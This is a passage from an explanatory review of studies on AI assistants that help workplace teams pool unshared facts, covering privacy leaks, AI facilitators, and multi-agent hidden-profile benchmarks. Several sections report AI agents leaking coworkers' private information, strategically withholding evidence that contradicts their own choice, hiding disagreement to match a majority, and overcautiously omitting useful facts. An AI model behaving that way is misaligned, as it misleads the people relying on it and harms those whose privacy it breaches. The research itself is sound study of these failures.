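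That person faces an awkward choice, because everyone in the new channel can then use whatever is connected to it. Opening all of Ben's files would share x3 and x4, but also much that Ana and Cleo don't need to see. Sharing only a short list of facts that Ben has approved would be safer, but he would have to know which of his facts matter. Teams with members from several departments probably have the most to gain from sharing what each member knows, and they are also the most likely to have permissions that keep members from seeing one another's files.

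### Leaks to the wrong colleagues

An assistant with broad access also has to judge what to repeat. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 artificial group chats between coworkers. In each, an AI assistant spoke for one employee and had notes about that person that mixed useful facts, such as when the employee could work, with private ones about health, family or immigration status. Each chat ended with a reasonable work question, and a careless answer could reveal private facts.

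One comparison measured how the audience affected leaks. The researchers told the assistant who should not receive the sensitive information, and said either that one colleague would see its reply or that the whole group would. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14% of the one-to-one replies and 27% of the group replies. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 10% and 23%. Leaks also rose in four of the five smaller models and fell slightly in the fifth, from an already high level.

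A separate test was closer to ordinary use because it left out the reminder about who should not know. It also measured usefulness as the share of answers that contained at least one useful fact from the notes. The results for GPT-5.5 show how much different safeguards reduce usefulness.

| Safeguard | Answers that leaked private information | Answers that used a useful fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 82% |
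| Moderately strict privacy instructions | 25% | 80% |
| Strict privacy instructions | 9% | 66% |
| Step-by-step privacy check | 13% | 72% |

Moderate instructions halved the leaks with almost no drawback. Stricter instructions had a drawback that matters for pooling, because an assistant that avoids saying anything sensitive also leaves out more facts the group could use. Suppose Ben wrote in his notes that he learned about X's weekend deliveries while arranging his shifts around hospital appointments. A good assistant would report the deliveries and omit the appointments. A careless one would report both, and an overcautious one would report neither.

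In follow-up questions on 200 of the chats, the frontier models often identified the participants and judged correctly what was suitable for the group, although they had leaked the information when answering the original question. Confusion about who was in the chat was therefore not the main cause, which suggests that better knowledge of the team would not be enough to stop the leaks.

The rates don't apply directly to a product such as Claude Tag. Another AI model wrote the chats, an AI judge scored the answers, and Ruzzetti and colleagues counted every disclosure of private information as a leak because the imagined employees had not given permission. They also put the private notes directly in the assistant's context. An assistant can't repeat a medical note that its channel has no access to, so permissions can prevent some leaks that instructions don't reliably prevent.

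Assistants can also confuse who provided which information. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. These assistants can expose stored data or mistake another person's words for their main user's. If an assistant wrongly attributed x3 to Ana, her colleagues would ask the wrong person to confirm it. The review included only studies that supported a specific risk, so it can't show how common these errors are.

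### Reasons to keep a fact back

People sometimes withhold facts on purpose. Zercher and colleagues' participants had little reason to do so, because every member earned a bonus if the team chose correctly, and the researchers picked an amount they thought would encourage effort without causing conflict. In most teams at work, members' incentives are less aligned. Ben might keep x3 to himself because he would have to manage the changeover if the company picked X, or he might save it for a meeting where his manager will hear him raise it.

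Once a fact is in the common store, an assistant has no career reasons to hold it back. But a common store could make people more careful about what they record. If Ben knows that an assistant may repeat anything in his notes to the whole team, he may stop writing down what gives him an advantage. The assistant's list would then look complete but lack the facts people have most reason to protect. Ana could not tell whether Ben was withholding x3 or had never known it.

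Crediting people for the facts they contribute might help, because Ben would still get recognition when the assistant reported x3. It would not help if he wanted the team to choose Y. Zercher and colleagues' experiment can't measure the size of this problem, because a shared bonus removes most of the conflict that would cause it.

### The same facts, explained differently

An assistant can give the whole team the same facts and still tailor its explanations to each member. It could first compile one list of all ten merits, with the name of the person who supplied each, and show it to all three members. It could then explain to Ana how x3 affects costs and to Cleo how it affects customers.

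The scientific team in Lindley and colleagues' study needed something like this. Its members came from biology, statistics, data infrastructure and machine learning. When one handed work to another, they had to improvise a translation between fields, and the original intent sometimes got lost. An assistant that explained a colleague's fact in the reader's terms might raise *w*, and a low *w* seems to have held back Zercher and colleagues' teams.

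Tailoring can also change which facts the assistant includes, as it did in Wang and colleagues' PRISK evaluation. With a fixed list of ten merits, a simple program could check that every explanation covers all ten and send back any that doesn't. Emphasis is harder to check, because an explanation could mention x3 in half a sentence after four paragraphs on Y. Showing the common list beside the explanation would at least let Ana see which merits the assistant had played down.

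Some research comes close to this design. Lindley and colleagues describe XSynth, a system by Li and others that maps each person's understanding of a project and combines the maps into a shared one. Members of ten design teams who tried it felt that their understanding of the project had become more similar. This result is self-reported, and XSynth merges separate views, whereas the design above would explain one set of facts in several ways. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the experiment with AI investment advisers, tailored advice while keeping the evidence the same, but not for teams.

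The main team experiments don't answer this question either. Zercher and colleagues gave each team one shared chat with Alex, so nobody received a personal explanation. Córdova and colleagues' private assistants sent members different messages, but had no common list of the candidates' ratings to explain.

A direct test could give every member of a hidden-profile team a private assistant that has all the facts. In half the teams, the assistants would explain the facts to every member in the same words. In the other half, they would adapt the explanation to each member's job and initial preference. Members would rate the importance of each fact before and after the meeting, which would show whether tailoring changed the weight they gave to colleagues' facts. The assistants should not recommend a candidate, because members could choose correctly by accepting the recommendation without weighing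 the facts.

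## Can an assistant get members to say what only they know?

An assistant that has none of the team's facts can still ask members for them. In several experiments, such prompting got people to share more, but groups also made better decisions in only one of them. Such prompting would suit Ana, Ben and Cleo if permissions kept their notes separate, because an assistant can ask Ben what he knows about X without reading x3.

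### A facilitator that knew none of the facts

The largest of these experiments is *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, by Mohammed Alsobay and three colleagues at Microsoft Research. They recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose which of three invented cities should host an international sporting event.

There were ten facts about each city. Some went to everyone, some to several members and some to only one. If a good fact adds a point and a bad one subtracts one, the full set of 30 facts gives Eldoron 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on each member's sheet, Myloria scored 3 and neither of the others scored more than 2. Like Ana, Ben and Cleo, all five members therefore had facts that favoured the same wrong option.

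Alsobay and colleagues compared groups with no facilitator, groups that saw a single reminder to share what they knew, groups with a sixth person as facilitator, and groups with OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. The human and AI facilitators had the same main instructions to hear from everyone and tally pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

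| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 (not significant) | 0.4 (not significant) | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose stated facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Members of the GPT-4o groups shared more facts without sending more messages than members of other groups. Most of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. The least active member of a group contributed 0.4 more new facts on average than in groups without a facilitator, while the most active member contributed about the same number.

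GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, for instance by telling one that the group had not heard from them yet. Human facilitators did this in 25% of their messages, and almost a quarter of the facilitators never did it. They were untrained participants, so a professional might have done better.

The final choices did not differ significantly between conditions. Based on 70 groups in each, GPT-4o is unlikely to have raised the rate of correct choices by more than about seven percentage points, and may have lowered it.

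### Why more sharing did not improve the choice

The gain in sharing was fairly small. An extra 2.9 facts is about a tenth of the 30 available, which in the supplier example would be like raising *p*, the chance that a member mentions a fact, from 0.3 to 0.4. Ana's average count for X would rise from 3.2 to 3.6, still short of Y's 4, and the chance that X finishes ahead in her count would rise from 8% to 18%. Even these figures overestimate the gain, because Alsobay and colleagues counted every distinct fact, including those that all five members already knew.

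The extra facts also did little to reveal the right answer. The facts that members mentioned put Eldoron ahead in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and in 60% of those without a facilitator. The groups with GPT-4o covered the three cities more evenly, so they may have spent some of their extra effort discussing Cragnio, the weakest candidate.

A bigger loss came after the facts were in the chat. Of the GPT-4o groups, 63% stated facts that favoured Eldoron, the best city, but only 23% chose it. So at least 40% of the GPT-4o groups stated those facts and then picked another city. This also happened in every other condition, but less often.

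Alsobay and colleagues estimated how a group's choice was related to the scores of the cities on the facts it had mentioned:

ln(odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria) = 0.395*E* − 0.734*M* + 0.054*C*.

*E*, *M* and *C* are the scores of Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio. A point for or against Myloria was associated with nearly twice as large a change in the odds as a point for or against Eldoron. With Myloria at 3, its score on every member's sheet, Eldoron would have needed about 5.6 points for even odds (0.734 × 3 / 0.395, leaving out the tiny Cragnio term), whereas a simple count would have put Eldoron ahead at 4.

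By these estimates, a bad point about the favourite counts almost as much as two good points about its rival. An assistant might therefore do better to ask Ana's team what could go wrong with Y than what is good about X. The estimates are only correlations, though, and groups that already doubted Myloria may have been more willing to mention its faults.

Researchers found the same problem with earlier software for group discussions. In *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making*, Dennis (1996) studied groups working on a hidden profile. Hilmer and Dennis (2000) noted in *Stimulating Thinking* that such software improved the exchange of information but often not the decision, probably because people did not process it.

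Hilmer and Dennis tried software that made members sort incoming facts into categories, so that they had to attend to each one. The effects varied with how the software did this. After Ben mentions x3, an assistant could similarly ask Ana where that fact belongs in her comparison of the two suppliers. The question would be meant to raise *w*, the weight she gives to a colleague's fact, whereas Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator worked mainly on *p*.

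### Why a later experiment had a better result

AI facilitation did improve decisions by 24 percentage points in the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues used. Chance would not easily explain the gap between that result and the one for the host cities, so something about the designs probably matters. The designs differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference is responsible.

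| | Choosing a city | Choosing a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| How to tell which option was best | Judge facts such as "higher than average humidity" | Count exceptional ratings |
| Payment | Flat fee | Bonus if all three chose correctly |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
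| When the AI posted | Every 90 seconds | When it rated a message as useful enough |
| What the AI did | Prompted members and kept a tally | Prompted members, summarised and argued against early agreement |

How the facts were divided among members may well explain the difference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' face-to-face groups did far better when one member favoured the best option from the start than when all three favoured the same wrong one. In the hiring task, one member's sheet pointed to the right candidate, so the AI mainly had to help that person win over the other two. The city groups may have had no member whose facts pointed to the right answer and who could win over the others.

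However, Alsobay and colleagues did not ask members to choose before the discussion. Almost a third of their groups without a facilitator chose Eldoron, so some people may have favoured it early despite the information on their sheets.

Another plausible explanation is the counting rule, which made running summaries so useful in the hiring task. A group that tallies a city's pros and cons still has to argue about how much humidity matters. Ana's team is closer to the city groups in both respects.

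Experiments that change one of these features at a time would settle the question. Alsobay and colleagues have released their experimental platform and all 14,343 messages from their groups, so other researchers could also test how a different facilitator would have responded to the same conversations.

### Asking questions and organising the answers

Hsu's (2026) master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, tested two parts of a facilitator's job separately. Teams of three worked on a hidden profile task in the messaging app LINE, with an AI agent as a fourth member. Depending on the condition, the agent asked members for information, pulled together what they had said, did both, or did not intervene.

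An agent that only asked questions got members to disclose significantly more unshared facts, but their decisions were worse. Members were also less satisfied and felt less in control of the decision. Hsu's explanation is that the questions produced more facts than members could handle without help putting them together.

The agent that only organised information made a better impression on members, who found it helpful, but it did not draw out enough new facts to improve their decisions. When one agent both asked questions and organised information, the organising offset some of the harm from the questions. Even so, the teams whose agent did not intervene chose correctly most often.

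This result is more worrying than Alsobay and colleagues' because it suggests that prompting can make decisions worse, not just fail to improve them. Their facilitator also did both jobs, asking for facts and keeping a tally. But Hsu lists the influence of members who were right from the start as a limitation of the study. Such members make a great difference in hidden profiles, and if by chance the teams without intervention had a few more of them, those teams would have had an advantage unrelated to the agent.

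The risk for Ana's team is that an assistant gets all six merits of X into the chat, but scattered across several messages, and the team then relies on the four merits of Y that everyone remembers.

### Arguments that come from the AI

An assistant can also contribute its own arguments. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this in groups that already had a recommendation from another AI model. Devil's advocates that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it. The experiment examined how groups use AI advice, so it is only indirect evidence about information pooling.

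Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, measured more directly whether such contributions change what people talk about. In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. Vuk and colleagues had compiled a list of arguments beforehand from a survey of 66 experts.

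After two, five and eight minutes, their bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered". It did not ask anyone to reply. In the first experiment, groups with the bot discussed an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages with the bot ranged from 16.2 to 17.4, compared with 15.4 without it. Telling participants that the bot was an AI made no significant difference.

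The increase was never larger than the three arguments the bot supplied, so participants may have been taking up its suggestions. The figures don't show that the bot prompted them to reveal anything they had been keeping to themselves. The bot also didn't make participation more equal.

The method depends on a list of what could be missing. Experts can supply one for a public debate, but in a hidden profile only members have the missing items. No outside expert knows that X delivered late last spring or that Ben heard about a new warehouse. An assistant could still use a general checklist of what usually matters in choosing a supplier, such as delivery, payment terms and support, and ask about any topic nobody has mentioned. That might prompt Ben to mention x3 without the assistant knowing that x3 exists.

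Adding arguments can also create a false balance. Vuk and colleagues' bot was as likely to add a weak missing argument as a strong one, which does little harm when the question has no right answer. But if Y is the better supplier and the team agrees on it for good reasons, a devil's advocate that keeps arguing for X would lengthen the meeting and might talk the team out of a correct choice.

An assistant without the facts cannot tell this situation from a hidden profile any better than the team can. Alsobay and colleagues, whose own facilitator encouraged even coverage of the options, note that a group short of time may be better off quickly dropping a clearly inferior option. An assistant would take less risk by asking "Does anyone know something in X's favour?" and accepting "no" than by arguing for X regardless.

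People may also dislike the broader discussion. In Vuk and colleagues' second experiment, participants with the bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute. In three of the four versions, they also rated the discussion as 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations less representative of different views, even though it contained more arguments.

### Speaking for a junior member

Some members keep quiet because speaking up is risky. Lee and colleagues created that risk in the experiment with their system for junior members. Three "seniors" and one "junior" discussed a promotion or the choice of a contractor, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

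Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with it. For the discussion with AI, half the groups had an AI that posted counterarguments, and half had an AI that also passed on the junior's private messages as its own. Juniors gave the following average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
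| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

So juniors were better off when the AI raised its own disagreements with the seniors than when it spoke for the juniors. In interviews, juniors said they had expected the AI to get their views heard, but then saw the seniors pass over them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI to speak, which it did only once every eight messages. One junior worried about who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

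Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the averages are rough. It is also uncertain whether the relay increased participation. Juniors with the relay typed about 709 characters on average, compared with 578 without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages.

Relaying could cause more problems for facts than for opinions. An argument can persuade people no matter who makes it, but people need to know where a fact like x3 came from. An unshared fact is already harder to believe because nobody else can confirm it. If an assistant posts x3 as its own, Ben can't explain where he learned it without revealing that he was the source, so his colleagues would have even less reason to believe it than if he had said it himself.

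Lee and colleagues did not test this. Their juniors disagreed because the instructions told seniors to be cautious and juniors to be bold, and none of the options was objectively correct. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), a study of people speaking through a proxy in face-to-face groups, uses a task closer to Ana's situation. Members choose a university president from three candidates and can identify the best one only by sharing facts that each holds privately. This task lets researchers check whether a relayed fact changes the decision, as well as how the member who held it feels.

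### Assistants that take the other members into account

Most of these studies used assistants shared by the whole group. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) instead compared personal assistants that considered only their own user with personal assistants that also considered the people the user was talking to. This is the closest available comparison between a user-tailored assistant and one that adapts to the team, although it concerned opinions rather than facts.

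Participants discussed a divisive political topic in groups of three or four over four three-minute rounds, and could switch groups between rounds. Each main condition had 20 sessions of 6 to 15 people. During the chats, GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore.

In what Huq and colleagues call individual assistance, the model used only the participant's own opinion and was instructed to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In relational assistance, the model also used the other group members' opinions and was instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. The idea comes from Relational AI, an earlier project by Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025) that used AI to support cooperation between people from different groups.

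Huq and colleagues measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, on a scale from −1 to 1. With relational assistants, which considered everyone's views, segregation fell by 0.135 on average, a significant change compared with sessions without AI. These assistants helped people who disagreed stay in the same conversation. Individual assistants, which pressed each user's own view, did not significantly change segregation, but differences of opinion between groups grew faster than they did without AI.

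It isn't clear that having access to the others' opinions made the difference. The two kinds of assistant also had opposite instructions about tone, and a polite assistant with no information about the rest of the group might have done as well. In a later set of sessions, participants without AI saw a standing instruction to acknowledge others and find common ground. This had no detectable effect on segregation, which suggests that advice alone is not enough, but it doesn't show whether the assistant's information or its tone was responsible.

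Continuing to talk with people who disagree helps a team pool information, because dissent tends to bring out more facts. But nobody on Ana's team disagrees. An assistant that knew Ben's opinion would learn only that he also prefers Y, and would find common ground immediately. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people made worse choices when they knew their colleagues' preferences, so passing opinions between assistants might even do harm. An assistant that takes the other members into account should probably know what each of them has information about, but not which option they favour.

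Suggested messages could also keep members from sharing facts that only they know. In Huq and colleagues' sessions, the AI wrote 45% of the messages with individual assistance and 37% with relational assistance, and people sent nearly all the suggestions they used unedited. With either kind of assistance, participants wrote four or five fewer messages of their own than people without AI. GPT-4o based its suggestions on opinions and on the chat, so it could not have suggested a fact that only the user knew. If Ana sends a suggested message about the merits of Y, she may not write her own message mentioning x1.

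### Interrupting people and putting them on the spot

Prompts take up attention that members could give to one another. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, while the human facilitators' averaged nine. Groups rated GPT-4o about 0.4 points more distracting on a five-point scale, and some participants complained of repetition or of feeling rushed. These drawbacks were modest overall, since groups did not find either facilitator very distracting, and members were about as willing to work with the same group again in every condition.

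Participants were more divided about being called on by name. It probably helped a lot to bring in quiet members, and one participant said it was a reminder to start sharing. Another felt pressured, "like it singled me out". That discomfort soon passes in a ten-minute chat between strangers with colours for names, but at work, a message to the whole team saying that Cleo hasn't contributed may reach her manager.

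A private prompt reaches one member without the rest of the group seeing it. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants with a shared assistant saw a nudge, compared with 22% of those with private ones, because everyone in the group saw each nudge the shared assistant sent. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research by Do and others, which found that private nudges worked better than public ones but that participants thought them less transparent.

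Privacy matters most when someone has a reason to stay silent. Ben may have learned x3 in confidence, or he may doubt that it is still true. A private assistant could ask him whether he knows anything relevant about X, is willing to share it, and can say where it came from. He could then raise it himself and give its source, or decline without anyone noticing. If he declines, though, Ana and Cleo will not know there was anything to ask about.

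## Can the members' assistants pool information for them?

Ben's assistant could also pass x3 directly to Ana's and Cleo's assistants. In this design, each assistant has its own user's facts, exchanges information with the other assistants, and reports back to its user before the meeting. Nobody has to interrupt a colleague or contradict a manager. But groups of AI agents have mostly done badly on hidden-profile tasks, except when something made them disclose their information.

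### Telling poor pooling from poor reasoning

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of AI agents. Each agent is a separate copy of a language model with its own facts.

In one task, four agents choose between three places of safety. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out West City. The other two agents hold a pair of facts that rule out East Town, which leaves North Hill. This task is harder than the supplier choice, where x3 by itself favors X, because an agent that knows only the river's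 level can't tell how much it matters.

Agents in a group could fail such a task because they don't share their facts or because they can't work out what the facts mean. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues also gave single agents all the facts. Averaged over 15 models, these agents answered correctly 80.7% of the time. Agents that each had part of the information were right 30.1% of the time after discussing it, so most of the failure came from pooling.

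GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some. This filter guarantees a performance gap before discussion, but it doesn't determine how much of that gap discussion closes.

The table shows how often individual agents or people gave the right answer. The DeepSeek results come from Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*.

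| | After discussion, with facts divided | With all the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 30% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 23% | 73% |
| People, the same three tasks | 39% | 60% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the original 15 models. The DeepSeek models are newer and reason almost as well when given all the facts, but they pooled much less information, so the problem persists in some newer models. GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people on the three tasks both attempted, but its groups were less accurate than the human groups.

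Accuracy after discussion was lower in larger groups, at 51% with three agents, 32% with four and 2% with seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes.

### Why agents leave facts out

Li and colleagues then changed the discussion in several ways, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

| Change to the discussion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| An extra agent summarised what the others had said | 10% |
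| Agents learned that their information might differ | 37% |
| Agents received an instruction to share everything | 47% |
| One of the four agents had to dissent | 49% |
| Every agent had to post all its facts before discussing them | 97% |

Once the facts were in the discussion, the agents used them well, whereas people in the human experiments often had every fact and still chose wrongly. In terms of the supplier example, the agents' main problem was a low *p* (the chance that a fact comes up), not a low *w* (the weight it gets).

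The transcripts fit this explanation. Agents in weak groups agreed before the unshared facts came up, with remarks such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". Agents in the best groups pointed out what was new to them, asked for missing facts and gave reasons when they disagreed. Li and colleagues conclude that most agents fail to consider what others might know but have not yet said.

That can't be the whole explanation. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) told each agent that no one else had its private notes. They ran nine models in August and September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

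In the researchers' own task, five agents on a hiring panel chose between two candidates. A shared briefing contained three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. A typical agent also had one private note favouring the weaker candidate and two favouring the stronger, so it saw the weaker one ahead by 4 to 3. If all five agents had such notes, the stronger candidate would lead by 11 to 8 on the combined information.

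Each agent could publish one note in each of three rounds, so a typical agent had time to publish everything it held. But reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to publish notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. If every agent published only the note that supported its choice, each would see the weaker candidate ahead by 8 to 3, and the wrong answer would look much safer than it did before the discussion.

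The older GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence but used it less well. When Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off or down in six models, groups of each model gained more from discussion.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found something similar among agents that were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping others. Groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models actively withheld information although they gained nothing by it. A more capable assistant may therefore be better at judging Ana's facts without being more likely to pass them on.

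### When one correct agent can persuade the rest

Agents also hide their disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues worked out when a few correct agents can turn round a group in which nearly everyone is wrong. A correct agent states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability *c*. When it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. When agents state their own answers, visible disagreement leads some to reconsider, and this increases the number of correct agents at a net rate *γ*. Correct agents become more numerous only if

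(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

For example, the limit is about 0.55 when *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5. If correct agents go along with the majority more often than that, the right answer disappears.

Instructions changed *c*. Agents hid disagreement less often when told to give their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else, and more often when told that the team valued agreement. An assistant told to keep relations smooth might therefore be a poor delegate.

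But under the formula, Ana's team can't recover, because at least one agent must be right at the start and all three assistants would begin by favouring Y. Mansuri and colleagues found that real groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the formula predicted, and that this happened when private evidence reached the others, which is the only way Ana's team could recover.

### Steering the conversation

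Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues built, adds a controller to the agents' discussion. The controller decides what kind of message should come next and which agent should write it, but it never answers the question itself.

After each message, every agent reports how probable it thinks each option is. The controller combines these reports with measures of the discussion into a single score, where lower is better:

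*J* = *α*_H *H* + *α*_D *D* + *α*_R *R* − *α*_G *G* + *α*_C *C* + *α*_P *P*.

*H* is the group's uncertainty, *D* the disagreement between agents, *R* how much the last message repeated, *G* how much new and relevant evidence it added, and *C* the length of the discussion. The *α* terms are fixed weights. *P* measures premature consensus. If the group's average confidence in the leading option exceeds 0.7 early in the discussion and *G* is below 0.3, *P* equals that confidence times (1 − *G*). Otherwise it is zero.

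Suppose the three assistants are on average 80% sure of Y, and the latest message mostly repeated y1, so *G* is 0.1. *P* is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, would respond to this confidence without evidence by having an agent challenge the leading answer. It can also ask an agent to explain a disagreement, to supply a new fact, or to contribute if it has said little. It assigns challenges and explanations to the agent whose view differs most from the average, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least, which is more likely to have something left to say.

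The rule-based controller allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if support for the leading option is strong, disagreement is low and the consensus isn't premature. Otherwise the agents continue until they reach the round limit.

Consilience also checks the controller's proposals by trying each possible action on a copy of the discussion and comparing the resulting scores. If the proposed action scores worse than the best one by more than a set margin, the system replaces it. Babu and colleagues set the margin from earlier discussions so that, under certain assumptions, the proposal in any given round has at least a chosen probability of falling within it. The guarantee applies to *J*, not to the correctness of the answer, so a discussion can meet it and still end in the wrong answer.

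On HiddenBench, the rule-based controller raised the average accuracy of group decisions across 12 models from 26% to 83%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 43% to 100%. The same 12 models averaged 70% when they had all the facts and no discussion.

Most of this gain seems to come from steering rather than the check. In a separate run without the check, the rule-based controller averaged 82% across the same 12 models. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of action at a time, accuracy fell most when they removed requests to agents that had said little.

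The comparison favors Consilience in one respect, because its messages are direct requests for facts that nobody has shared, while agents in the ordinary discussion took turns. Babu and colleagues did not report a comparison with the much simpler method of making every agent post all its facts first, which brought GPT-4.1 to 97% on its three tasks.

An agent with one or two private facts can easily post them all. Ana's assistant might have years of her email, most of it irrelevant and some of it confidential, so it would have to choose what to share. A controller that repeatedly prompts agents for relevant facts could be more useful in that case, but its gains may be smaller. On a travel-planning test that Babu and colleagues generated, the best controller reached 67%, compared with 50% for ordinary discussion.

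### Agreement that means little

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gives a reason to discount agreement among three assistants that report the same conclusion, even though it might reassure their users.

Shao used records of 100 human groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each person, Shao created an agent that started with that person's pre-discussion answer. The agents then held their own discussion without seeing what the people had said. They ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either in ordinary chat mode or in a mode with extra reasoning.

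About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and counting them makes full agreement look rarer among humans than it was among those who took part. So Shao also compared the 45 groups in which everyone had posted. All members ended with the same answer in 51% of the human groups, 85% of the chat-mode groups and 96% of the reasoning-mode groups. The agents agreed about as often when Shao made every discussion run to its full length, so stopping rules don't explain the difference.

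On the original puzzle, 84% of all 100 groups in reasoning mode agreed on the right answer, compared with 11% of the human groups. Shao also replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same. The reasoning-mode groups still agreed 99% of the time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

Agents can agree without communicating. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other on the original puzzle, 91% of reasoning-mode groups still agreed on an answer, though only 31% of chat-mode groups did. Copies of one model can make the same inference separately. If Ana, Ben and Cleo's assistants all run on the same model, their agreement on Y is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

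The puzzle had no unshared facts, so the study doesn't measure pooling. It relied mainly on one model, although another, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did. The point it adds to HiddenBench is that a team can't tell from its assistants' unanimity whether they have pooled their facts.

### Assistants that argue for their users

In the studies so far, the agents had no users to please. Researchers have built agents that represent people with different views, but these agents were designed to combine preferences rather than hidden facts.

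In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing invented people divided a budget between four priorities. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. None of these advantages depends on having better information.

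In another experiment, 746 people tried three ways of taking part. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 for having an agent represent them in one, and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI. People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. If users can choose, they may therefore prefer assistants that push their case.

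An assistant can also represent its user too vaguely. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where agents deliberate for absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored memories were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an assistant should ask Ana about the suppliers before it speaks for her, since a general profile is unlikely to contain x1.

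Members may also keep things from their own assistants. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models this as a game in which each person decides how much to reveal to a representative, and the team's decision is the average of what the representatives express. Averaging preferences would not help Ana's team, since all three members prefer Y.

No published experiment appears to have given agents both unshared facts and a user's preference to adopt, so how tailoring affects the information they exchange is conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Mansuri and colleagues, who found that reasoning models published evidence for their own choice. Those models based their choices on their own information, not on a user's preference.

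If an assistant that has adopted Ana's leaning behaves the same way, it will tell the others about y1 to y4 and leave out x1 and x2. Ben's and Cleo's assistants will do likewise. Each assistant hears only what it already knew, so each still counts four merits for Y and two for X. But Ana learns that three assistants have conferred and all recommend Y.

Advocacy could help a team whose members disagree. If Ben preferred X, an assistant that argued hard for him would have a strong reason to mention x3 and x4, and it might not give in to the other two. On HiddenBench, one dissenting agent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy. But groups with two or three dissenters did worse than groups with one, so giving every member a stubborn advocate might stop the assistants from reaching any conclusion.

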